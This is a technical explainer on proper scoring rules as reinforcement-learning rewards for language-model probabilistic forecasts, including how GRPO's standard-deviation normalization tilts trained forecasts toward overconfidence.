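# Proper scoring rules as reinforcement learning rewards for probabilistic forecasts

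## Scoring a probability and training a model on the score

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by comparing the stated probability with the outcome. Meteorologists devised the first scoring rules to judge weather forecasts, and economists use them to draw out what people believe. The most useful rules are the proper ones, under which a forecaster can expect the best score by reporting honestly. Researchers have recently begun to use proper scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a language model writes many responses, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write responses like those with higher rewards. The honesty guarantee comes from a theory about a forecaster who picks a report to maximize an expected score. A language model in training does something a little different, so it is not obvious how much of the guarantee carries over.

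*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives this example of a forecasting question: will the US consumer price index show a year-over-year increase of at least 4.0 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' March 2026 report? The model sees only information from before a cutoff date and must state a probability. Suppose that this information supports 70 percent. Some weeks later the answer is known to be yes or no, but nobody ever observes the 70 percent, so the reward can depend only on the stated probability and the answer. The problem is to find a reward that makes 70 percent the best probability to state.

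Rewarding a model with the probability it gave to the actual outcome encourages it to exaggerate. If an event happens in seven cases out of ten, a forecast of 70 percent gets a reward of 0.7 in those seven cases and 0.3 in the other three, for an average of 0.58. A forecast of 100 percent gets 1 in the seven cases and 0 in the other three, for a higher average of 0.70.

To state what a better reward must do, write p for the probability of a yes given the information available, q for the probability that the forecaster reports, and y for the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. A scoring rule pays S(q, 1) after a yes and S(q, 0) after a no. Its average payment is

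S(q; p) = p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if S(p; p) ≥ S(q; p) for every p and every q. It is strictly proper if, in addition, the two sides are equal only when q = p. A rule that gives 1 for a forecast on the right side of 50 percent and 0 otherwise is proper, because no other forecast has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51 percent and 99 percent get the same score. A rule that gives every forecast the same score is also proper but not strictly proper.

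Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea of proper scoring to Brier, who in 1950 sought a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" and proposed the quadratic score, now called the Brier score. Good put forward the logarithmic score in 1952. McCarthy gave the first clear statement of properness in 1956, and Savage made proper scores a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971. Most later work cites the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a technical report whose journal version appeared in 2007. Gneiting and Raftery treat a score as a reward, while Waghmare and Ziegel, like most recent statisticians, treat it as a penalty. Because training maximizes rewards, higher is better in all the formulas that follow.

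The classical theory treats p as the forecaster's private belief. It is far from clear what a language model believes, but training does not need that interpretation, because the frequencies of real outcomes are enough. Waghmare and Ziegel state the result in those terms: over many pairs of information and outcome, a strictly proper rule gives the highest average score only to the forecaster whose report, for each piece of information, equals the probability of a yes given that information.

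Three strictly proper rules come up again and again in work on language models:

- The log score is S(q, 1) = ln q and S(q, 0) = ln(1 − q).
- The Brier score, as a reward, is S(q, y) = −(q − y)², that is, −(1 − q)² after a yes and −q² after a no.
- The spherical score is S(q, 1) = q / √(q² + (1 − q)²) and S(q, 0) = (1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²).

The table gives their values for a noncommittal report, the honest report of 70 percent and a very confident report. The last rows show the negative absolute error, which equals the failed reward above minus a constant.

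| Rule | Report q | Score if yes | Score if no | Average if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Log | 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| Log | 0.99 | −0.010 | −4.605 | −1.389 |
| Brier | 0.5 | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.250 |
| Brier | 0.7 | −0.090 | −0.490 | −0.210 |
| Brier | 0.99 | −0.0001 | −0.980 | −0.294 |
| Spherical | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Spherical | 0.7 | 0.919 | 0.394 | 0.762 |
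| Spherical | 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.703 |
| Absolute error | 0.5 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| Absolute error | 0.7 | −0.300 | −0.700 | −0.420 |
| Absolute error | 0.99 | −0.010 | −0.990 | −0.304 |

Raising the report from 0.7 to 0.99 gains something after a yes and loses something after a no. When p is 0.7 a yes is 2.33 times as likely as a no, so the move pays unless the loss exceeds 2.33 times the gain. Under the log score the loss is nearly ten times the gain, under the Brier score about five and a half times, and under the spherical score a little less than five. Under absolute error loss and gain are equal, and the confident report wins. (Readers who compare figures across papers should know that Gneiting and Raftery sum the squared error over both answers, yes and no, which doubles every Brier value in the table.)

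A little calculus shows that the pattern is no accident of the numbers chosen. The derivative of the average payment with respect to the report is

- Brier: 2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q = 2(p − q)
- Log: p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q))
- Absolute error: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

For the Brier and log scores, the derivative of the average payment is positive while q is below p, zero at q = p and negative beyond it, so the average payment has a single peak at the honest report. For absolute error, the derivative does not depend on q. It is positive if p is above one half, which makes 1 the best report, and negative if p is below one half, which makes 0 the best. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, find that, of all powers of the absolute error, only the square gives a proper rule.

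### What smooth proper rules share

The Brier and log derivatives are both (p − q) times a positive factor. Buja and colleagues show that this holds for all smooth proper rules on a yes-or-no question, in a result that they trace to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966. Each such rule has a weight function w(q), nowhere negative, with

dS(q, 1)/dq = (1 − q) w(q) and dS(q, 0)/dq = −q w(q).

Weighting the first expression by p and the second by 1 − p gives the slope of the average reward, (p − q) w(q). Where w is positive, the average reward rises with q when q is below p and falls when q is above p. The weight function scales the slope at each q, and the rule is strictly proper exactly when w is positive almost everywhere. Absolute error has no weight function, because its yes branch would require w = 1/(1 − q) and its no branch w = 1/q, which are equal only at q = 1/2.

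For the Brier score, w is 2 everywhere. (Buja and colleagues list it as 1, but the constant only changes the scale.) For the log score, w is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at a report of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. For the spherical score, differentiation gives w = (q² + (1 − q)²)^(−3/2), which falls from 2.83 at q = 0.5 to 1 at q = 0 and q = 1. The honest report, q = p, gives the highest average score under all three rules, and a small error lowers that average by about ½ w(p)(q − p)². Under the log score, a very small error therefore lowers the average score about 25 times as much around 99 percent as around 50 percent. Under the Brier score the loss is the same in both places, and under the spherical score it is smaller around 99 percent.

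The weights can be interpreted in terms of decisions. Someone who loses c on a false alarm and 1 − c on a missed event should act only when the forecast exceeds c. Each threshold c gives a crude score, the loss from the decisions based on the forecast. Buja and colleagues, building on a 1989 theorem by Schervish, show that a proper rule is a mixture of these scores, with weight w(c) on threshold c. The log score puts very heavy weight on people who act at 1 percent or who act only above 99 percent.

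Changing the weight w(q) in the mixture produces new rules. Buja and colleagues define a beta family, with w(q) proportional to q^(α−1) (1 − q)^(β−1). Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier score up to scale, and α = β = 0 gives the log score. Turtel and colleagues train with two other members of the family as rewards. The weight peaks at 12.5 percent in Beta(2,8) and is concentrated around 50 percent in Beta(8,8). Savage constructs the same rules from any convex function G by setting S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) and S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q). G(p) is then the average score of an honest forecaster, and w is the second derivative of G. For the Brier score, G(q) is −q(1 − q).

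The differences between strictly proper scoring rules matter mainly for imperfect forecasters, such as a language model partway through training, because the rules all rank a perfect forecaster first. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives an example in which the Brier score and the log score rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders.

### From a score to a training signal

In ordinary statistics, one fits a forecasting model by adjusting its parameters along the gradient of the score, which works because the reported probability is a smooth function of those parameters. This method doesn't work directly for a language model that states its forecast in words. The model generates its text by random sampling, including the characters that state the probability, such as "70%". The score depends on those characters, and one can't differentiate through the random choice that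 produced them.

Reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty by adjusting the probabilities of whole responses. Researchers call the model a policy, a probability distribution π(o | x) over responses o to a prompt x. A rollout is one sampled response, including its reasoning and final forecast. A program reads the probability from the end of the rollout, waits for or looks up the outcome, and computes the reward r. If the program finds no probability, it assigns a fixed penalty, which Turtel and colleagues set at −1 for the Brier reward. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average reward.

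The slope of that average has a convenient form. Since a small change in π(o | x) equals π(o | x) times the change in its logarithm, the gradient is the average, over rollouts, of

(r − b) · ∇ log π(o | x),

where ∇ log π(o | x) is the change of parameters that makes the rollout o more likely. This is the policy gradient. The number b is a baseline. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one whatever the parameters are, so a number that does not depend on the sampled response adds nothing to the gradient on average. What a good baseline does is reduce the scatter. Without one, a Brier reward, which is never positive, would push every sampled rollout down, merely some less than others. With one, r − b is positive for rollouts that did better than usual and negative for the rest. This difference is (an estimate of) the advantage of the rollout.

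The baseline can even depend on the outcome, because the model's text doesn't affect whether inflation reaches 4 percent. Several current methods use this fact when they sample a group of G rollouts for the same question, score them all on the same outcome, and compare each score with the others.

Suppose that four rollouts report 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, that the reward is the Brier reward, and that the baseline is the group's average. These are the resulting advantages:

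| Report | Advantage after a yes | Advantage after a no | Average if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.123 | +0.228 | −0.018 |
| 0.6 | −0.033 | +0.118 | +0.013 |
| 0.7 | +0.038 | −0.013 | +0.023 |
| 0.9 | +0.118 | −0.333 | −0.018 |

Training pushes hardest toward 0.9 after a yes and toward 0.5 after a no. A forecast of 0.7 scores best only in the average over both outcomes. Strict properness applies to that average, shown in the last column, but for each outcome, training uses only one of the two middle columns.

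Here lies the difference from the tasks for which researchers built these methods. In mathematics or programming the same answer to the same problem always earns the same reward, typically 1 if correct and 0 if not. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, point out that in forecasting, as in laboratory experiments, chance enters the reward itself, and ask whether the popular algorithms still work. The algorithms differ mainly in how they turn rewards into advantages:

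| Method | Advantage of rollout i | Matches the policy gradient on average? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | r_i − V(x), where V is a learned prediction of the reward | Yes |
| RLOO | r_i − average reward of the other G − 1 rollouts | Yes |
| ReMax | r_i − reward of the response built from the likeliest next tokens | Yes |
| GRPO | (r_i − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε) | No |
| Unnormalized GRPO | r_i − group average | Yes, times (G − 1)/G |

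PPO, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to predict the reward and uses its prediction, updated at each token (a unit of text), as the baseline. The second model requires substantial memory and computation. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, instead uses the average reward of the other rollouts in the group, and ReMax uses the reward of one additional response. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO, group relative policy optimization, to train a model on mathematics. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline, subtracts it from each rollout's reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, with a small constant ε added to prevent division by zero.

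The factor (G − 1)/G in the last row arises because the average subtracted from a rollout's reward includes that reward. Bereket and Leskovec derive this factor, which shrinks the expected advantage to three quarters of its true size with four rollouts per question and to seven eighths with eight. The factor is the same for every report, so it doesn't change their ranking, and a larger step size compensates for it. Dividing by the standard deviation can move the favored report away from p, because the divisor generally differs between a yes and a no outcome. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Liu and colleagues published in 2025, omits the division, and Turtel and colleagues chose it partly for that reason.

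The "yes" entries in the table apply only to the advantage. In principle, clipping the updates introduces a separate bias. PPO clips by discarding changes that would move a rollout's likelihood too far from its value at sampling, which lets it use one batch of rollouts for several updates. GRPO clips in the same way, and clipping can be combined with any of the five advantages.

### Judging the forecasts afterwards

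The score that trained a model can also evaluate it, on questions held back from training, but a single average hides what kind of mistakes the model makes. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the questions to which a model gives 70 percent, about 70 percent should come out yes. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the forecasts into bins, takes in each bin the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps:

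ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |ȳ_b − q̄_b|,

where n_b of the N forecasts fall in bin b, ȳ_b is the share of them that came out yes, and q̄_b is their average forecast. Turtel and colleagues and Bereket and Leskovec use ten bins, as do Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, who train models to state how confident they are in their own answers.

A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. In the training set of Turtel and colleagues, 27.0 percent of the questions resolved to yes, so a model that answered "27 percent" to every question would have an ECE of zero there. It would lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC). It compares each event that happened with each that did not, and equals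 the share of these pairs in which the event that happened has the higher forecast, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged.

The Brier score responds to both qualities, and a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 separates them. Put all forecasts with the same stated value q_k in a group, let n_k be the size of the group and f_k the share of its events that happened, and let f be the share over all N questions. Then the average of (q − y)², here as a penalty, is

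Σ_k (n_k / N)(q_k − f_k)² − Σ_k (n_k / N)(f_k − f)² + f(1 − f).

Murphy calls the terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how much outcome frequencies differ between the groups, and higher resolution lowers the penalty. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so no forecaster can change it.

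Suppose a model assigns 70 percent to fifty questions, thirty of which resolve yes, and 20 percent to fifty others, ten of which resolve yes. The overall rate of yes is 40 percent. Reliability is half of 0.1², or 0.005; resolution is 0.2², or 0.04; and uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The Brier score is therefore 0.005 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.205. Correcting the 70 percent forecasts to 60 would lower the score by only 0.005, and any larger improvement has to come from better distinguishing the questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no.

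The uncertainty term is also a baseline for published results. Turtel and colleagues tested their models on questions of which 28.5 percent resolved to yes, so forecasting 28.5 percent every time would give a Brier score of 0.204. Their starting language model, before any training on forecasts, scored 0.186.

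## What a policy-gradient learner is rewarded for reporting

The forecaster of the classical theory picks one report. A language model samples its report, so the same question may get 60 percent in one rollout and 80 percent in the next. Write π(q) for the probability that the policy states q on a given question, whatever reasoning comes before it. The average reward over outcomes and rollouts is then

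J = Σ_q π(q) · S(q; p).

The policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the expected scores S(q; p), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Under a strictly proper rule, S(q; p) is largest only at q = p, so the best policy always reports p.

For the Brier reward one can also see what every other policy loses. If q̄ is the policy's mean report and Var(q) the variance of its reports, then

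J = −p(1 − p) − (q̄ − p)² − Var(q).

The first term is the unavoidable uncertainty of the event, the second is the penalty for being wrong on average, and the third is the penalty for varying the report. With p = 0.7, a policy that reports 60 percent half the time and 80 percent the other half has the right mean but scores 0.01 less per question than a policy that always reports 70 percent. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Judging with Confidence* for language models that judge which of two responses people would prefer, where p is the share of annotators who prefer the second. Their proof also covers rollouts that contain no readable number. The reward is 1 − (q − y)² for a valid report and 0 for an unreadable one, and the best policy never produces an unreadable report. Varying the report also lowers the expected log reward, because it is a concave function of the report.

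The result says where the maximum is, and it leaves open whether training gets there. Take the simplest possible policy, with one adjustable number θ_q for each report and π(q) proportional to exp(θ_q). Its gradient is

dJ/dθ_q = π(q) · (S(q; p) − J).

Reports with an above-average expected score become more likely, and the rest become less likely. As the policy improves, the average score J rises and more reports fall below it. The factor π(q) makes the gradient tiny for a report the policy rarely produces and zero for one it never produces, so training can only select among forecasts the model sometimes makes. For example, a policy that always states 50 percent has no gradient, even if 70 percent would score better.

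### Baselines and group averages

A baseline b drops out of the average update because its contribution is

E[b ∇ log π(o | x)] = b Σ_o π(o | x) ∇ log π(o | x) = b Σ_o ∇π(o | x) = b ∇1 = 0.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives this as a corollary for a constant baseline b. The calculation works for each outcome separately, so it also holds when b depends on the outcome, provided that the model's choice of words doesn't depend on the outcome.

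The group average includes the rollout's own reward, and a line of algebra separates the two:

r_i − (1/G) Σ_j r_j = (1 − 1/G) · (r_i − average of the other G − 1 rewards).

The last bracket is the RLOO advantage, so unnormalized GRPO's advantages equal the RLOO advantages times 1 − 1/G in every group.

It remains to check that the other rollouts' rewards make a legitimate baseline, which is not quite obvious, because all rollouts share one outcome and their rewards rise and fall together. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, settle the matter by fixing the outcome first. Given y, the rollouts are independent draws from the policy, so for two different rollouts i and j

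E[r_j ∇ log π(o_i | x) | y] = E[r_j | y] · E[∇ log π(o_i | x) | y] = 0.

The second factor is zero by the calculation above, so the product is still zero after averaging over yes and no, and the expected update is (1 − 1/G)∇J for any group of two or more. This proof works for any number of possible answers, whereas Bereket and Leskovec derived the factor 1 − 1/G for yes-or-no questions.

Here is the arithmetic for one group of three rollouts, with p = 0.7 and the Brier reward:

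| Report | Reward if yes | Reward if no | Centered, if yes | Centered, if no | Centered, average | RLOO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.013 | −0.020 |
| 0.7 | −0.090 | −0.490 | +0.027 | +0.027 | +0.027 | +0.040 |
| 0.9 | −0.010 | −0.810 | +0.107 | −0.293 | −0.013 | −0.020 |

The honest report is the only one that gains on average, and each figure in the centered column is two thirds of its RLOO neighbor, as it should be with G = 3. (Dividing each outcome's advantages by their own standard deviation would make 0.9 the favored report.)

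It may look odd that 0.7 gains the same amount whatever happens. For the Brier reward the centered advantage has a simple form. Let q̄ now be the group's mean report, v the variance of its reports, and d_i = q_i − q̄. Then

A_i = v − d_i² + 2d_i(y − q̄).

The outcome affects the advantage only through the last term, which is zero for a report at the group's mean. On average the last term is 2d_i(p − q̄). When the group's mean equals the true probability p, its average is zero for every report, and the remaining terms favor reports close to the mean. When the whole group is far from p, the last term dominates. For example, with p = 0.7, reports of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have average advantages of −0.103, +0.007 and +0.097, so training moves the policy toward higher reports.

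### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation treats p as a number that does not depend on the report. Suppose instead that publishing a forecast q makes the event happen with probability 0.6 + 0.2q. A forecast of 75 percent would then match the event's probability exactly. Yet a forecast of 83 percent has a higher average Brier reward, −0.183 against −0.188, because it makes the outcome more certain, even though the event would then happen only 77 percent of the time. Training on questions that have already resolved avoids this problem because the model's forecasts cannot change past events. The problem may return when people act on a deployed model's forecasts.

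Training on past events creates the opposite danger, that the outcome influences the report. If the text the model sees reveals the answer, the probability of a yes given that text is 0 or 1, and a strictly proper rule gives the highest reward for reporting that value. The model then learns to look for clues that will be missing when it forecasts future events. Turtel and colleagues guard against this with their cutoff dates. For the question of whether the Trump administration will announce a suspension or end of the 50 percent tariffs on imports from India before March 1, 2026, the model can see only articles published by January 15, and a separate resolver determines the answer from later articles without seeing the forecast. Ye and colleagues, whose model searches for its own evidence, restrict every search to articles dated no later than the forecast. They also train only on events that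 happened after the model's public release, so it cannot have memorized the outcomes from its original training text.

The guarantee also requires fresh outcomes, but the training set holds only one outcome for each question. Repeating a question in training repeats its outcome. If that outcome was yes, the average reward for the question is S(q, 1), which is highest at a report of 100 percent. A model that had memorized every training outcome could report 0 or 1 accordingly and get the perfect Brier reward of 0, while honest reports on questions with a 70 percent chance of yes would average −0.21. For this reason, Ye and colleagues state their theorem for the whole population of questions, of which the training data are only a sample.

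It is less clear how much repetition matters in practice. Turtel and colleagues trained for 200 steps with a batch size of 32, which covers at most 6,400 questions, less than one pass over their 7,076. Li and colleagues made a single pass over 50,000 prompts with one label each. But Bereket and Leskovec made sixteen passes over the results of a gene-perturbation experiment, and the models they trained without standard-deviation normalization were still well calibrated on held-out perturbations. A small model with a low learning rate may not memorize much.

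Finally, the policy must be able to state p. Li and colleagues assume that it can give the right number for every question. In the gene experiment, the model could answer only in percentages from 1 to 99, so the best available report for an event with a probability of 0.3 percent was 1 percent. Using one set of parameters for all questions is a more serious limit. If the model cannot correct one forecast without making another worse, it has to compromise, and the compromise depends on which strictly proper rule is used, even with perfect optimization.

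### Evidence that the model never found

The probability p depends on the information that one has, and a model that does its own research partly decides what information that is. Write p_all for the probability of a yes given everything in the dated collection of articles, and p_read for the probability given only what the model has found in it. Let D(a, b) = S(a; a) − S(b; a) be the expected loss from reporting b when the true probability is a. For the Brier reward this is (a − b)². Proposition 1 of Ye and colleagues splits the average distance from the best possible score into two parts:

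average shortfall = average of D(p_all, p_read) + average of D(p_read, q).

They call the first part the information gap and the second the reporting gap.

Suppose the model misses a decisive article that would have supported a forecast of 90 percent in half of such cases and 50 percent in the other half. Without the article, the best forecast, p_read, is 70 percent, but the model reports 80. The information gap is 0.2², or 0.04, and the reporting gap is 0.1², or 0.01, for a total of 0.05. Direct calculation gives the same total, because the report differs from the fully informed probability, p_all, by 0.1 in half of the cases and by 0.3 in the other half, and the average of 0.01 and 0.09 is 0.05. The two gaps add up exactly because p_read is the average of p_all over the situations that the model cannot tell apart. This again assumes no leakage, since the equality would fail if search results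 contained information from outside the dated collection.

One reward can therefore train both skills. A rollout that finds the decisive article scores higher on average, so the policy gradient makes its searches more likely along with its report. But because the reward is a single number, a better average score does not show which gap has closed. The score can improve even if one gap widens, as long as the other shrinks by more.

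The proposition also allows one resolved event to score forecasts made on several dates. Each date has its own p, and expected scores add up across dates whether or not the outcomes are independent. The implemented update is slightly different in one variant of the system, where the model keeps a notebook from date to date. It applies each forecast's reward only to the text written on that date, so a note that improves a later forecast gets no credit for it. The model may also read different articles in different rollouts of the same group, whereas the paper's proof about group averages holds the evidence fixed. This is harmless for mean-centering, because the general argument still applies if the searches count as part of the rollout.

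### Paying for a sampled answer

Some models compute a probability for each answer in a fixed list instead of writing their forecast as text, which allows a different reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes this reward, which comes from an open-source project by Anthony Maio. The program samples an answer according to the model's probabilities and gives a reward of c − q, where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and q is the probability the model gave to that answer.

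Suppose the model gives yes a probability of 90 percent when the true probability is 70 percent. Sampled yes answers earn 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, and sampled no answers earn 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so training shifts probability from yes to no. When the model gives yes 70 percent, both averages are zero and the shift stops. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone favors the most likely answer over an honest report. Without subtracting the model's probability, training would therefore push yes to 100 percent.

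In general, let q_a be the probability of answer a and c_a its correctness. The expected update is

Σ_a q_a (c_a − q_a) ∇ log q_a = Σ_a (c_a − q_a) ∇q_a = −½ ∇ Σ_a (q_a − c_a)².

This update is half the gradient of the Brier reward that sums squared errors over all answers. On a yes-or-no question the two squared errors are equal, so the update equals the gradient of −(q − y)². *SanSi* (2026) combines the reward with a group average and finds that this multiplies the update by the usual factor (G − 1)/G.

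The derivation treats the reward c − q as a fixed number once the answer has been drawn, although q depends on the parameters. This makes the update follow the gradient of a proper score, even though the reward is not a proper score. The expected reward is Σ_a q_a (p_a − q_a), where p_a is the true probability of answer a. On a yes-or-no question, it is highest at q = (2p + 1)/4, which is 60 percent when p is 70 percent. Differentiating through the reward as well would therefore train the model to hedge toward 50 percent.

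Antunes and colleagues see a use for this method when the only feedback is whether the chosen answer was right. For example, an office that sends a document to one department learns whether that department was competent to handle it, but not which other department would have been. For a resolved forecasting question the full answer is known, and they prefer to train directly on the score, which has the same optimum without the sampling noise. The accuracy results in *SanSi* fit that view. In three runs, the sampled-answer method reached between 71.6 and 71.7 percent, and supervised training between 71.3 and 72.6. The sampled-answer method had lower ECE in all three runs (0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 against 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079), though three runs is a small sample.

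A model can also combine the two routes by writing out its reasoning and then computing the probabilities directly. Training can then differentiate the score through the final probabilities and use the policy gradient only for the reasoning text. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* describes one such system, OpenJev-RLCD, which uses the same proper score for both the direct gradient and the policy gradient.

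### Several updates from one batch

The proofs above apply to updates computed from rollouts of the current policy. When PPO or GRPO reuses a batch, the rollouts come from a slightly outdated policy. The algorithms correct for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio outside a set range, commonly 20 percent either side of 1.

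Clipping can upset the balance between yes and no outcomes. In the group of three, the report of 0.9 gets a push of +0.107 in 70 percent of cases and −0.293 in the other 30 percent. The less frequent push must be larger for the average to be negative. If clipping stopped both at the same distance, the upward pushes would outweigh the downward ones because they are more frequent, and an overconfident report would become more likely. Ye and colleagues' proof doesn't cover repeated clipped updates, although their own training uses clipped steps. The danger may be small in practice, since Bereket and Leskovec found almost no effect on calibration in simulation, even with very tight limits.

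## What dividing by the group's standard deviation does to the forecast

After subtracting the group average, standard GRPO divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take again the three rollouts that report 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on an event with a 70 percent chance, with the Brier reward. Their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.100 after a yes and 0.229 after a no. Division gives these advantages:

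| Report | Centered only, average | Divided, if yes | Divided, if no | Divided, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.013 | −1.336 | +1.162 | −0.587 |
| 0.7 | +0.027 | +0.267 | +0.116 | +0.222 |
| 0.9 | −0.013 | +1.069 | −1.279 | +0.365 |

The report of 0.9 now has a higher average advantage than the honest one. (Some programs compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, which shrinks all the divided values by the same factor and leaves their order alone.)

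Before the division, the report of 0.9 loses 2.75 times as much after a no as it gains after a yes. A yes is only 2.33 times as likely as a no, so the report loses on average. After the division, the loss is only 1.2 times the gain, so the report gains on average. The Brier reward discourages overconfidence because rewards within the group differ much more after a surprise than after the expected outcome. Dividing by their standard deviation puts both outcomes on the same scale, which removes most of the deterrent.

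### The tilted target

Write μ₁ and σ₁ for the mean and standard deviation of the rewards after a yes, and μ₀ and σ₀ for those after a no. The average advantage of a report q is then

p · (S(q, 1) − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) · (S(q, 0) − μ₀) / σ₀.

Without the two divisors, this would be the ordinary advantage for an event of probability p. With them, it is a positive multiple of the ordinary advantage for an event of a different probability,

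p̃ = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

A strictly proper rule gives the highest expected score to a report of p̃, so p̃ is the tilted target, the probability that training favors in place of p. In terms of odds, the probability of a yes divided by that of a no,

odds(p̃) = odds(p) · σ₀/σ₁.

For the group of three, p̃ is 0.843, and 0.9 wins because it is closer to 0.843 than 0.7 is.

The formula is exact for any one group with fixed reports. Averaging over groups is harder, because the divisor changes with the sampled reports and each rollout's own reward affects it. Bereket and Leskovec derive the formula as an approximation by assuming a large group and ignoring the dependence between the group's mean and its standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove that it holds in the limit as group size grows, for any number of possible outcomes and a fixed body of evidence. Both versions add GRPO's small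 constant ε to each spread. The target equals the true probability only if the rewards have the same spread under every outcome.

Ye and colleagues also give a simple reason why normalized rewards cannot, in general, keep the honest report optimal. Suppose we multiply every reward after a yes by ten. For an event with a 70 percent chance, the report with the highest average reward is now 7/7.3, or 96 percent. But the group's mean and standard deviation after a yes also grow tenfold, so if ε is zero, the normalized advantages do not change. GRPO therefore trains the same way on the original and the multiplied rewards, so it cannot lead to the best report for both.

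The size of the tilt depends on the policy. Bereket and Leskovec estimated advantages for an event with a 70 percent chance under three policies, using the log reward and groups of 1,000. When the policy spread its reports evenly between 0 and 1, the normalized advantages were close to the true ones. When its reports gathered around 0.7, normalization overstated the advantage of higher reports, and when they gathered near 1 it did so far more. The Brier reward gave a similar pattern. Using continuous versions of the three policies and the Brier reward, the formula gives these targets:

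| Distribution of reports | σ₁ | σ₀ | Tilted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.70 |
| Peak near 0.7 | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.79 |
| Mean of 0.98 | 0.0016 | 0.037 | 0.98 |

A policy can therefore start training with almost no tilt and develop one as it learns. As its forecasts move toward 0.7, the rewards become more spread out when the outcome is no than when it is yes. This raises the target above 0.7, and moving toward the new target raises it again. Because the target changes with the policy, Ye and colleagues warn that the formula gives only the direction of the next update, not a single objective that the whole training run maximizes.

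### Reports that cluster around one value

The feedback is easiest to follow when all the reports lie close to some value q. Let s be their standard deviation. A small change in the report changes the reward by the slope of the scoring rule times that change, so the spread of the rewards is approximately the size of the slope times s. For every smooth proper rule the slopes are (1 − q)w(q) after a yes and −q w(q) after a no, where w is the rule's weight function. This gives

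σ₁ ≈ (1 − q) w(q) s and σ₀ ≈ q w(q) s.

In the ratio σ₀/σ₁ both w(q) and s cancel, which leaves q/(1 − q), the odds of q. If ε is negligible,

odds(p̃) = odds(p) · odds(q).

The target does not depend on the scoring rule, so it is the same for the log, Brier and spherical rewards. Bereket and Leskovec conjectured that strictly proper rules in general produce overconfidence under GRPO, but did not prove it. This calculation confirms the conjecture for clustered reports whenever the policy is close to the truth.

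With p = q = 0.7, the odds of the target are 2.33², or 5.44, so the target is 0.845. The three-report group, whose reports are fairly far apart, already had a target of 0.843. If the policy moved all the way to 0.845, the new target would be 0.927, and repeating the process would give 0.967 and then 0.986. The log-odds of the target always equal the log-odds of the current reports plus the log-odds of p. The policy therefore never reaches the target, and the reports drift to 1 if p is above one half and to 0 if p is below. Bereket and Leskovec's simulations ended at the most extreme reports available.

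The drift can improve the forecast at first. If the true probability is 70 percent and the policy reports 30, the target is 50, which is closer to the truth. But the drift continues after the policy reaches 70 percent. For an event with a 50 percent chance, the target equals the reported probability q, whatever its value, so to a first approximation, training does not correct a policy that reports 80 percent on a fair coin.

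The advantages themselves show what has happened to the scoring rule. When reports are close together, the normalized advantage of report i is approximately (q_i − q̄)/s after a yes and the negative of that after a no. Its average is

(2p − 1)(q_i − q̄)/s.

The factor 2p − 1 is the slope of the average reward under absolute error, an improper rule under which the best report is always 0 or 1. Near any report q, a smooth proper rule differs from absolute error because its slopes after a yes and a no differ in size, in the ratio of 1 − q to q. Normalization makes the sizes equal. This approximation holds for any group of two or more closely spaced reports.

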